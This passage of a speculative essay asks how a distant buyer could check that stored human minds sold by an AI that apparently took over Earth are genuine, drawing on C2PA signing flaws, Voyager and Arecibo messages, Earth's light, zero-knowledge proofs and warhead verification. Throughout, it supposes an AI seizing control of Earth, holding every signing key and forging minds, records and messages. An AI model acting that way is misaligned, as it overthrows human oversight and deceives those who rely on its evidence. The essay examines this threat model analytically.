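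Nikon (2025) announced such a service for its Z6III camera on August 27. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign pictures the camera hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he got a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He converted the picture into Nikon's own file format, put it into a file from a second camera, and used the multiple-exposure mode to get it signed.

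Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites kept accepting the false images.

Even a Nikon camera with no bugs would sign a photograph of a screen, because a signature covers only what happens after light reaches the sensor. It shows that the holder of a key signed certain bits, so every signature in a chain can be valid even if the original record is false. Haber and Stornetta recognized this problem in 1991 and conjectured that no purely algorithmic scheme could make a photograph more credible than a time-stamp does.

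For a stored mind, the first link is the scan that turns a living brain into a file, and the seller owned the scanner. After the takeover, the seller also holds the signing keys of every camera maker, hospital and government on Earth, except any keys their owners destroyed in time. It can sign an invented woman's birth certificate with the Lisbon registry's real key, and nobody is left to revoke that key. More elaborate cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, also can't verify that first link.

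Bayer and colleagues note that a signature remains good evidence if someone time-stamped it, along with its document, before the key was compromised. A birth certificate that the registry signed in 1990 would qualify if its hash had left the Solar System before the takeover.

### What humanity has already sent

The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, carry records that might seem to meet the requirement. Each record is a gold-plated copper disc with greetings in 55 languages, music and more than a hundred pictures. Its cover has a small patch of uranium-238 that works as a clock. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so anyone who finds the disc after 300 million years should see that 4.5% of the uranium has decayed.

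The disc also holds the brainwaves of Ann Druyan, who helped to make the record. They were recorded for an hour while she thought about the history of Earth and about being in love, and the team compressed the hour into about a minute of sound. If the seller offered a scan of Druyan, a buyer could in theory run it and check whether it produces similar brainwaves. This would be a weak test, because electrodes on the scalp pick up only the combined activity of millions of neurons, and the seller has copies of the recording and could adjust a fake to match it.

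The bigger problem is that the seller can reach the disc first. Voyager 1 is only about one light-day from Earth, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would catch it in about ten days and could destroy it or swap the disc. The uranium clock wouldn't expose a swap, because a forger can fake its age as easily as a crystal's. Voyager is also unlikely to reach a distant buyer by itself. At 17 kilometres a second, it will cover about 17,000 light-years in 300 million years, which isn't enough to leave the Galaxy.

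Radio messages are safer, because nothing can overtake them. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent 1,679 bits towards a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The bits form a simple picture that includes a human figure, the structure of DNA and a row of planets. In 2008 a Ukrainian dish sent 501 messages from members of the public to the star Gliese 581, where they will arrive in 2029. Radio and television broadcasts have been leaking into space for longer, though nobody aimed them at a target.

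A civilization that recorded these signals would know that something on Earth drew pictures of humans before any seller was likely to be in charge there. The 2008 message would also give it the words of a few hundred real people. But the signals contain too little to check a mind against, and the seller has all the same texts. The 64-byte root would have been more useful than any of these signals, and the Arecibo message could have held three copies of it.

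The seller can't replace a message that is already on its way, but it can send imitations afterwards. It might transmit greetings in human voices for a thousand years after the last human had gone into storage. A listener who had heard only the later signals would have no way to tell that they were imitations, and even one who had heard them all would need to know when the takeover happened to identify the genuine ones.

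### A warning sent in advance

In 2025, James Miller proposed sending aliens a new kind of message, a warning about Earth's AI. It would tell them not to run anything that Earth sends. It would also state a rule that aliens should treat an AI better if it treated its own makers well, and that humanity would do the same for any AI the aliens had made. A misaligned AI would learn of this rule during its training, and might decide that keeping people alive and well was worthwhile. If the warning slowed the AI's expansion, the AI would also gain slightly less from a takeover.

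Miller suggests borrowing the transmitters used to communicate with distant spacecraft and aiming partly at the Andromeda galaxy, because distant civilizations would gain the most time to prepare. He concedes that if humanity later built an AI it could trust, aliens might refuse to believe that AI, and that campaigning for the plan could make people who worry about AI look odd. He is less concerned that the message would reveal Earth to hostile aliens, since Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years.

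Commenters were mostly unconvinced. One objected that the aliens are too far away, in unknown directions, and that the broadcast would need enormous energy. Another thought any nearby aliens would already know the situation, so the broadcast would change nothing, and called the idea too whimsical to deserve money that could save someone's life. A defender replied that the broadcast is really meant for the AI on Earth, and compared it to shouting out of the window that a man called Jack is about to kill you. You don't know whether the police are outside, but you hope Jack will worry that they are.

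The energy objection seems weaker than it sounds. The Arecibo telescope's beam was as bright as a transmitter of about 20 trillion watts sending in every direction. At Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, an ideal receiver about 110 kilometres wide could pick up one bit a second from it, and the telescope would have to be aimed a few thousand times to cover the whole galaxy. At 300 million light-years, the receiver would have to be as wide as the Earth. Receivers of these sizes seem feasible for a civilization that might buy goods worth whole stars, though that doesn't tell us whether anyone is listening.

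Miller's message wouldn't give a buyer of minds a way to check whether a hostile AI controlled Earth. The rule about rewarding kind AIs has the same gap, because an AI that killed everyone could claim the reward too. Such an AI could also follow Miller's warning with a message calling it a hoax. But a warning with a root attached would give the buyer a reason to check and something to check against, if humans sent it while they still controlled the transmitters.

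## Earth's light as an independent record

Telescopes can collect evidence about Earth that nobody meant to send. Earth has reflected sunlight for about 4.5 billion years and leaked radio waves for about a century. A buyer that recorded light from before the takeover has an independent record of Earth, because the seller cannot overtake that light or a radio message.

### Light's head start

Light that leaves Earth at the same time as the seller's ships reaches a buyer at distance D earlier than the ships by D/v − D/c, where v is the ships' speed and c is the speed of light. If the buyer is a billion light-years away and the ships travel at 0.8c, the light takes a billion years and the ships take 1.25 billion. The last light from before the takeover therefore passes the buyer 250 million years before the ships arrive. Faster ships would shorten this gap but couldn't eliminate it. The seller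 could make contact much sooner by radio, but even its first message would arrive after the light that had left Earth earlier.

The expansion of the universe widens the gap slightly. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models self-copying probes that spread between galaxies. A wave of probes moving at speed u covers a distance of ∫ u dt/a(t) in coordinates that expand with the universe, where a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today. By this formula, the light in the example takes about 1.04 billion years to arrive and the ships take 1.31 billion, a gap of roughly 270 million years.

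That figure assumes the seller keeps stopping to build and refuel. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that a coasting ship loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, while a frontier that resupplies itself keeps its speed. With coasting ships, the gap would be about 290 million years.

The expansion of the universe also limits who can ever receive the light. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), light that leaves us now will never reach galaxies beyond a redshift of about 1.8, or roughly 16 billion light-years away today. A frontier moving at 0.8 of light speed would get only about 13 billion light-years, so anyone between those two distances could see the takeover but would never meet the ships. Objects that coast would cover much less distance. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General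 Relativity* (2022) calculates that stars thrown out of a galaxy at a tenth of light speed would never get farther than about 850 million light-years.

### How far away a buyer might be

The "grabby aliens" model of Hanson and colleagues gives the most detailed estimate of when we might meet another civilization. It assumes life must pass through several very unlikely steps before it can spread between the stars. With n such steps, the chance of completing them by time t rises as t^n. In the model, civilizations that succeed all expand at the same speed until they meet each other, visibly changing the space they occupy.

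Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three unknowns from observations. They infer the number of steps from the history of life on Earth, and the birth rate by assuming that humanity's date is a typical starting date for such a civilization. They infer the speed from the absence of visible alien territory. Slow expanders' territory would appear as patches in the sky much larger than the full Moon, while fast expanders follow so closely behind their own light that few observers see them before they arrive. We see no alien territory, so the expanders are probably fast. Unfortunately, this also gives light less of a head start on them.

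The table gives the middle half of results for two of their scenarios. The last two columns are calculated from the meeting times, ignoring cosmic expansion. They assume the buyer's frontier has long been moving towards Earth at the same speed as the seller's, so it meets Earth's light on the way.

| Expansion speed | Time until we meet aliens | Distance from Earth to the meeting place | Light's lead at the buyer's frontier |
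|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of light speed | 490 million to 2.2 billion years | 240 million to 1.1 billion light-years | 160 to 740 million years |
| 3/4 of light speed | 190 to 880 million years | 140 to 660 million light-years | 27 to 126 million years |

A billion light-years is thus towards the far end of the range, but buyers could be much farther away. Kipping notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and instead assumes that civilizations appear at a steady rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If civilizations spread at nearly the speed of light, they would fill half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a billion had produced one. At Kipping's density of galaxies, that is one civilization per cube 15 billion light-years on a side. Hanson's civilizations are closer together largely because the hard steps make most of them start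 late, and so at around the same time.

### What shows from a distance

Oxygen is the oldest sign of life on Earth that an ordinary telescope could pick up. When a planet crosses the face of its star, some starlight passes through its atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular colours. Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021), in *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth*, found 1,715 stars within 326 light-years from which Earth could be seen crossing the Sun at some time in the past 5,000 years, and another 319 from which it will become visible in the next 5,000. Observers near the first group with instruments like ours could have classified Earth as a living world, as observers elsewhere could have for about a billion years. Human radio waves have already passed 75 of these stars.

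The view exists only from a strip of sky about half a degree wide, or roughly one direction in 200. Observers outside that strip would have to separate Earth's reflected light from the Sun's, which is about seven billion times brighter.

Signs of people are harder to detect than oxygen. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far away the best instruments now built or in development could detect today's Earth. The table gives some of these ranges. Its last column shows how much the telescopes would have to be scaled up to work from a billion light-years away, assuming the same observing time and that the required area grows with the square of the distance.

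| Signal | Range with present technology | Collecting area needed at a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Radar aimed at planets and asteroids | 12,000 light-years | 2 × 10^14 m² |
| Transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 light-years | 8 × 10^18 m² |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | 5.7 light-years | 9 × 10^17 m² |
| Mobile-phone networks | 4 light-years | 2 × 10^21 m² |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years | 2 × 10^22 m² |

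Radar has by far the longest range, but it goes out in a narrow beam. The Arecibo telescope's beam covered only about a hundred-thousandth of the sky at a time, according to calculations in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011). The telescope was also rarely in the mode that is easiest to detect. A particular buyer would probably never have been in the beam.

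Nitrogen dioxide's signature in Earth's light travels in all directions, but Sheikh and colleagues used the gas's peak level, from 1980, which has since fallen by half or more. A buyer would have had to observe light from the few decades when the level was high.

### Using a star as a lens

None of these detections gives a picture of the planet. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) reviews conventional designs for taking such a picture and finds that even the largest fall short in either sharpness or light collected by factors of a thousand to a million.

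The Sun could make up much of the difference. Its gravity bends passing light and brings it to a focus more than 548 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet* (2020) calculates that a one-metre telescope there could map a planet 98 light-years away in 10-kilometre steps, enough to show continents and changing seasons. The telescope would move around within the image and sample the light at many points, and a computer would use those samples to reconstruct what the planet looked like. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) tests this reconstruction on a real picture of Earth, with complications such as the glow of the Sun's outer atmosphere, moving clouds and errors in the telescope's position.

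An alien civilization could use its own star in the same way. But a star used as a lens can resolve only about as much detail as a telescope as wide as the star. From a billion light-years away, a lens the size of the Sun would blur together everything within about 4.5 million kilometres, so Earth would appear as a single dot.

### Sharpness and photons

A telescope of width B can separate details of size l at distance r if B is about 1.22 λr/l, where λ is the wavelength of the light. The next table applies this to green light. One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

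| Smallest visible detail | Width needed at 1,000 light-years | Width needed at a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km (a large country) | 6,300 km | 42 AU |
| 10 km (a city) | 640,000 km | 4,200 AU |
| 1 m (roughly a person) | 42 AU | 670 light-years |

Two small telescopes 42 AU apart can distinguish details as fine as a single mirror 42 AU wide could, if the buyer can combine their light precisely enough. They also have to collect enough light, and how much they collect depends on the area of their mirrors.

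In *Are we visible to advanced alien civilizations?*, Osmanov (2023) calculates the resolution and light collection needed to see a structure 10 metres wide from 3,000 light-years away. Telescopes 10 AU apart would be sharp enough to show it, but each would have to be about three million kilometres wide to collect a million photons from it in an hour. Osmanov concludes that only a civilization using the whole energy output of its star could build such telescopes, which could have shown it the pyramids of Egypt.

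Earth as a whole could be observed from a billion light-years away. It reflects about 10^35 photons a second, so a collector of roughly 10^16 square metres, about 20 times Earth's surface area, would catch one of them each second. Made of film weighing one gram per square metre, the collector would require the mass of an asteroid about two kilometres wide. If photon counts were the only limit, it would need about three years to detect nitrogen dioxide at the 1980 level.

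A buyer at that distance could not identify individual people from Earth's light. Catching even one photon from a sunlit square metre of ground in an hour would require a solid mirror wider than the orbit of Neptune. Recognizing someone would take a great many photons, and the person would have to be outdoors, under a clear sky and not moving much.

### Whether the buyer was watching

A buyer a billion light-years away can't wait until the ships arrive to start looking, because the light will have passed 250 million years earlier. A young civilization may not have existed then. On Earth, the first mammals evolved into people who build telescopes in less time than that.

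The buyer would also have no warning. In the grabby aliens model, each civilization sees the other's territory before they meet, but the first sign of the seller's expansion is light that left after the takeover, so it arrives just after the light from the human era. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without changing the stars' appearance very much, so the buyer may see even less.

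The buyer must therefore have recorded Earth before it had any special reason to, which it could do by recording everything. The figures Hanson and colleagues use imply about eight million galaxies within a billion light-years, with something like 10^15 stars. Suppose the buyer logs one photon a second from one planet around each star, at ten bytes per photon. A million years of this would fill 3 × 10^29 bytes, about twice the size of the compressed brain images of everyone alive. A civilization that owns many stars could easily store this much, though it would need many large collectors to cover the whole sky. It might well want such a survey for its own safety or out of curiosity, but it would have to keep the data for hundreds of millions of years.

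### Echoes and black holes

A buyer that missed Earth's light when it first passed might later catch some that took a longer route. In 1572 the astronomer Tycho Brahe saw a star explode. Some of the explosion's light set off in another direction, hit a dust cloud hundreds of light-years from the star, and scattered towards Earth. *Tycho Brahe's 1572 supernova as a standard type Ia explosion* (2008) reports the spectrum of this echo, which showed what kind of explosion Tycho had seen.

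A light echo of Earth would be far less useful. The exploding star was more than 10^19 times brighter than the sunlit Earth, and dust would mix Earth's light with the Sun's. Dust clouds also have depth, so light from different dates arrives together. *On the nature of Tycho Brahe's supernova* (2022) notes that the spectrum of the supernova's echo blends several stages of the explosion. An echo of Earth might similarly blend light from several centuries.

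Black holes scramble Earth's light less than dust does. Holz and Wheeler showed in *Retro-MACHOs* that some light makes a half-turn around a black hole and comes back towards its source. Santos, da Silva and colleagues (2025) applied this to Earth and the giant black hole at the centre of our Galaxy in *Black holes as gravitational mirrors*. The returning light would show Earth as it was 52,000 years ago, when Neanderthals were alive. But it would be magnitude 61, so faint that a telescope with a one-square-metre mirror would catch a photon roughly every nine million years. Dust in the Galaxy could make it much fainter. *The galactic center black hole as a possible retro-lens* estimates that dust would dim the Sun's reflection from magnitude 47 to about 100, a factor of 10^21.

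A buyer that begins looking when the ships arrive also needs light that has taken a detour of the right length. In the billion-light-year example, light from just before the takeover must have travelled an extra 250 million light-years. A black hole halfway between Earth and the buyer would have to be 375 million light-years off to the side. Many black holes will be in suitable places, but none would send the buyer enough of Earth's light to show anything about people.

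### Asking other civilizations

A buyer that didn't record Earth's light as it passed could look for another civilization that did. That civilization must have been recording already, because the buyer can't ask it to start in time. Light that has passed the buyer is still on its way to more distant civilizations, but a request to record it would travel no faster and leave later, so it would always arrive too late.

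A witness's report can replace a record that the buyer failed to make, but it also can't reach the buyer before the light from the events it describes. *A Thousand Problems in Cosmology* (2013) includes a puzzle in which two observers can each see some galaxies that the other can't, and asks whether one can tell the other about them. In the expected answer, the message takes so long that the light from those galaxies arrives no later than the message does.

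Suppose a witness is 100 million light-years beyond the buyer, on the far side from Earth. The last human light reaches the witness 100 million years after passing the buyer, and the witness's report takes another 100 million years to come back, arriving 50 million years before the ships. Reports from more than 125 million light-years beyond the buyer would arrive after the ships, and the buyer would have to wait for them before paying.

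Witnesses closer to Earth have a better view, but the seller reaches them sooner. A civilization halfway between Earth and the buyer sees the takeover 500 million years after it happens, and the ships arrive 625 million years after the takeover. If the civilization's report reaches the buyer within 1.125 billion years of the takeover, it was sent before the ships could have arrived. The seller might have written any later report. A buyer should also check that an early report came from its stated origin, and prefer several witnesses in different directions, because their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement between a million minds from one seller.

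Witnesses in our own Galaxy would have the best view and could have seen buildings, but a buyer shouldn't count on nearby civilizations having recorded Earth. Osmanov estimates that one would probably be close enough to see buildings if the Galaxy contained at least 650 very advanced civilizations. Hanson and colleagues are much more pessimistic. In their model, the Galaxy is unlikely to have ever had even one other civilization unless fewer than about one in 10,000 civilizations goes on to spread across the universe.

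### The seller knows what happened

Even a perfect record of Earth's light wouldn't show that a mind came from a human brain, because the seller knows Earth's true history and can make invented minds match the light or any other record. If the light shows that Lisbon was cloudy on a certain day, the seller can give an invented woman from Lisbon a memory of clouds that day. The light record only means that the seller has to tailor its invented minds to Earth's history instead of making generic ones.

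Earth's light limits what the seller can say about events visible from space. If cities burned during the takeover, a buyer with sharp enough pictures would know that a mind that remembered that summer as peaceful had been edited. But the seller knows which events were visible and can confine its lies to what happened indoors.

A buyer might reply that no archive is complete, and ask about things that its telescopes had recorded but the seller had failed to keep. Suppose a meteor explodes over the ocean and only a sailor on night watch sees it. A genuine scan of the sailor contains the flash, but if nobody wrote it down, an invented sailor has no reason to remember it. The seller also doesn't know at the takeover what future buyers will ask.

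This test is good in principle, and it works even with unreliable memories if the buyer can question enough minds. Suppose genuine people correctly remember whether it was cloudy on their wedding day 90% of the time, and a seller without records guesses correctly 70% of the time. With about 60 weddings on different days, the answers would typically favour one explanation, genuine memory or guessing, over the other by about a thousand to one.

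Suitable questions are hard to find. The event must have been visible from far away, someone must have noticed and remembered it, and the seller must have no other way to know about it. People scanned at the takeover remember at most about a century, which is the best-documented century in history. Weather satellites have photographed clouds since 1960, so a seller that kept their pictures wouldn't have to guess the cloud cover at most weddings. The seller has the resources to keep everything it finds. If it scanned the sailor before inventing his shipmates, it would know about the meteor too.

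The questions are even harder to answer from farther away. From a billion light-years, a buyer would need about 3 × 10^20 square metres of mirror to collect 100 photons in an hour from a city-sized patch of daylit ground or cloud. The 10^16-square-metre collector would have about a 1 in 400 chance of catching a single photon from the meteor, even if the explosion gave off a quarter as much light as the one over Chelyabinsk in 2013. It could record the whole Earth's brightness each day, but nobody on Earth would remember how bright the planet had been.

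The reply is stronger if the seller took over in a hurry. A war might have destroyed many archives before the seller could copy them, and the last weeks would be the worst documented, though survivors would remember them vividly. But the same war may also have made it hard for the seller to save the people.

### Faces and voices on the air

Of all Earth's light, leaked television and radio come closest to being evidence about individuals. A broadcast interview can record someone's face, voice, name and opinions on a known date. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) notes that television carrier waves cover all of the space near Earth, whereas radar is detectable at greater distances but only in a few directions.

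Detecting a broadcast is much easier than watching it. An analogue station puts much of its power into a steady carrier wave about 0.1 hertz wide, while the picture is spread over roughly five million hertz and competes with far more noise. A listener can find a weak signal by adding it up over several hours, but this also mixes together everything broadcast in that time. Billingham and Benford give the example of the Cosmic Call, a message sent to nearby stars in 1999. A telescope like the one that sent it could detect its energy from 108 light-years away but could read the message from only three.

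Television signals are weaker. Billingham and Benford put their effective power in one set of bands at about five megawatts, too little for a telescope like the large Parkes dish in Australia to detect even from the distance of the nearest star. By their formula, a civilization a billion light-years away with an ordinary cooled receiver would need a dish with nearly the area enclosed by Earth's orbit to detect the carrier signal, and one about a fifth of a light-year wide to recover the picture.

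The buyer would also have to separate stations that use the same channel. Separating two stations 300 kilometres apart would take receivers spread over roughly 1,700 light-years. As Earth turns, each station comes into view for only about an hour at a time, so the buyer would get pieces of programmes.

A civilization 100 light-years away could watch Earth's television more easily. It would need about 3 × 10^16 square metres of antenna, only three times the area that a distant buyer needs to see Earth at all. But the seller's ships would arrive 25 years after the light from the takeover, so the civilization would have to send its recordings onwards quickly.

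These recordings could include broadcasts missing from Earth's archives. Early television was mostly live, and broadcasters often kept no copy or wiped the tape to reuse it. Suppose a witness has recorded a 1958 quiz show of which no copy survives on Earth, and the seller offers the mind of a woman who was a contestant on it at 20 and was scanned in old age. If the buyer keeps the recording secret and she correctly describes her opponent, the joke that fell flat and the question she got wrong, then her file must contain information about that evening. The seller would find it hard to get that information except from someone who was there or watching.

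Even so, the seller might have scanned her opponent and invented her from his memories. The buyer could make this harder by asking about something the opponent couldn't have known, such as what she wrote on a card shown only to the camera. Few people offered for sale could take such a test, because most people have never been on television, and the seller can watch recent programmes, which survive in many copies.

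## Inspecting the goods and the seller

Few people left any trace in Earth's light, so a buyer who wants to know whether a particular woman was real may be able to examine only her file and the seller. The seller will want to limit how closely the buyer examines either. A buyer who has read the whole file has a copy of it and no longer needs to pay.

### Arrow's paradox

The same problem affects the sale of any information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that a buyer can't know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Even a buyer who pays can ruin the market, because he can reproduce the information for almost nothing and sell it himself. Property rights would solve part of the problem, but two civilizations that have just met probably don't share a court that could enforce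 them.

Stored minds are particularly hard to verify by inspection. A buyer who reads every bit of a woman's file has a perfect copy of her but still doesn't know whether she lived on Earth, whereas an engineer who reads a secret recipe for steel can test whether it works. Full inspection would therefore give away the goods without establishing their value. An honest seller has as much reason to limit inspection as a dishonest one, so the buyer can't treat a refusal as evidence of fraud.

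Arrow suggested that buyers might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past, but a civilization buying its first minds has no such average.

### Samples and sealed boxes

The seller could give away a few minds to help sell the rest. It first commits to all eight billion files with a single hash, and the buyer then picks some at random to examine in full. If a fraction f of the files are fabrications and the buyer's tests detect each fabrication with probability d, the chance that n sampled files all pass is (1 − fd)^n. The table shows roughly how many files the buyer must examine for a 95% chance of catching at least one fake.

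| Share of files that are fake | If the tests catch every fake | If the tests catch 1 fake in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |

Even a sample of three million minds would be less than 0.04% of the stock. Random sampling also defeats a seller that keeps a few thousand real people for display and invents everyone else. But if the buyer has no test that can tell a good fake from a scan, d is zero, and the buyer could examine all eight billion files without catching one. A zoo that wants only 300 people might take its free sample and leave, so the seller would probably charge for samples.

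Another option is a sealed box that reads a file, wakes the mind, questions it, reports only "pass" or "fail", and erases everything. A real person would wake up to an examination and then be erased. If each test reports one bit, a million tests reveal at most 125 kilobytes of a file that may be zettabytes in size.

The two sides would have trouble agreeing on who builds the box, because the buyer's might secretly keep a copy and the seller's might pass everything. Arms-control researchers call such a device an information barrier. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, warn that proving an information barrier has no hidden back doors is exceedingly difficult and may never be done satisfactorily.

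### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number.

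1. Alice secretly prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, he accepts that the bags did too.

If Bob counts 5,249 marbles in each bucket, he can't tell that each bag held 37, because he doesn't know that the buckets started with 5,212. Alice could try to hide a difference between the bags by rigging one pair of buckets to cancel it, but there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair unopened. If they repeat the procedure six times, her chance of fooling him every time is one in a million.

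Cryptographers can do something similar with files. Glaser and colleagues note that any mathematical proof can be turned into a zero-knowledge one. A seller could therefore prove that it holds a file matching a commitment it broadcast long ago, and that the file passes any test the buyer can write as a program. The program might count neurons, check that the genome is human, or compare two sisters' memories of a kitchen. The seller could then deliver the file in encrypted form, prove that it is the one that passed, and sell the short key that decrypts it. This removes much of Arrow's paradox, although one side still has to hand over the payment or the key first.

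The buyer can also protect its own secrets with a related technique, secure two-party computation. This would let it compare a contestant's memories with a private recording of a quiz show without giving the seller the recording or receiving the contestant's file. The cryptography would only keep the recording secret, so the buyer would still need the recording as evidence.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot establish that a file came from a living brain, because it tests only the file. A seller that invents a woman and commits to her file can truthfully prove that the file matches the commitment and passes the buyer's tests.

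### How to check a nuclear warhead

Arms inspectors face a similar problem with physical objects. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle some of their nuclear warheads. Each wants to know that the other is destroying real ones, but neither will let foreigners see how its warheads work. Treaties such as New START have avoided the issue by counting missiles and bombers. If a future treaty counts warheads, a country could hand over fakes and keep the real ones.

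Inspectors could check a warhead against a list of properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser and colleagues point out that a country that knows the list also knows which fakes will pass. They prefer to compare each warhead with a template, which is a warhead the inspectors already accept as genuine. A buyer who checks only whether a mind seems human is also relying on a list of properties, so the seller knows what to imitate.

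Glaser wanted to verify a nuclear warhead without learning anything about it, and David Dobkin told him that computer scientists like himself call this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed the idea into *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In the protocol, the host (the country that owns the warheads) has to convince a visiting inspector that they are genuine.

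1. The host secretly preloads arrays of neutron detectors with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes with the template and which with the warhead under test.
3. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into its array.
4. If the object is genuine, its image and the negative add up to a uniform blank, which reveals nothing about the design. If it isn't, the differences show.

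A host with a fake warhead could prepare a negative to match it, but the inspector might use that negative with the template instead. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on objects made of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a black hood. The detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to hack. One object was identical to the reference, and four had different patterns of cubes. The method confirmed the identical object without revealing its pattern and could pick out objects that differed significantly.

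Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a host that presents nine fakes and one genuine reference. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host has at most a 19% chance of passing one round. A host that tries this also risks revealing its secrets, because a mismatch produces an image that isn't blank.

Vavrek and colleagues tested a rival method, better at distinguishing isotopes. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object and then strikes a foil, which the host has made from secret amounts of the same materials. The inspector sees only the combined signal. In their experiment, the researchers could use it to tell uranium plates from a lead hoax. The method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees more than a pass or fail.

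These methods show only that one object matches another. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that every measurement depends on the template being authentic, and they leave open how to establish that. They suggest that inspectors could arrive unannounced at a random launch site and take a warhead from a missile on active duty. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) similarly relies on the "situational context" of a randomly chosen weapon. This reasoning seems sound, because a country would weaken its own defense by putting duds on many of its missiles, and it doesn't know which one the inspectors will pick.

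### Who could be the reference human?

To get a reference human in the same way, a buyer would have to find a place where the seller needs its stored humans to be genuine. It's hard to think of one, because the seller probably doesn't depend on stored humans for anything except the sale. If the seller used them for research, the buyer could ask for a random mind from the laboratory. But invented minds might work just as well for the research, and the buyer would have only the seller's word that the laboratory existed.

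The other possibility is a human the seller never had, though a buyer can't count on there being one. A spacecraft could have carried people or frozen brains out of the Solar System before the takeover, but the seller could probably catch anything humans had built. An alien probe could also have visited Earth and scanned somebody.

A reference human would also prove less than a reference warhead. Warheads of the same model are nearly identical, so a close match is good evidence that a warhead is real, but people differ much more. A file that matched the reference exactly would be another copy of that person. One that matched only in general ways, such as its wiring or the damage done by ageing, could be a forgery by a seller that had studied millions of real brains.

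The reference human would be more useful as a witness. Suppose she is a woman who left Earth before the takeover and whom the seller never scanned. She remembers her brother, her schoolfriends and a few hundred other people, and some of what she remembers about them was never written down. The buyer can compare her memories with the seller's files on those people. Comparing the files only with each other would prove little, because they all come from the seller, but her memories don't. If her brother's file correctly records who broke a window in 1987, the seller must have learned it from him or from somebody else who knew. The evidence is weaker for those of her brother's friends she never met, because the buyer would have to check their files against his memories, which the seller may have edited.

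### When programs can read each other

A buyer that could trust the seller would only have to ask whether the minds were genuine originals. People can't read each other's intentions directly, but an AI might be able to show its code. Game theorists have studied what programs could achieve if they could read each other's code.

The sale is roughly a prisoner's dilemma. The seller would most like to be paid for junk, and the buyer to get real minds without paying. But if both cheat, each does worse than if both had been honest.

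Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program to a computer that can compare the programs' texts. If both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither gains by switching, so selfish players can cooperate even if they meet only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

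This version fails if the two programs differ by even a comma, and two alien civilizations are unlikely to submit identical programs. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that usually simulates the other program and copies its choice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers. Simulation also requires the buyer to run the seller's code, which Miller proposes warning aliens never to do.

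These programs control only what their owners do next. A seller could bind itself to respond to payment by delivering the file it had committed to, but the buyer also needs truthful testimony that the seller scanned a real woman a hundred million years ago, and the program can't guarantee that.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to players with secrets. In its example, two countries are close to war over territory, and one doesn't know how strong the other's army is. A strong country could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also find its weak point, which its rival could then attack. So it may keep them out and end up fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each country's program disclose its secrets only if the other program has accepted suitable terms, such as not attacking the weak point. They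 prove that this makes efficient agreements possible even when unconditional disclosure would fail.

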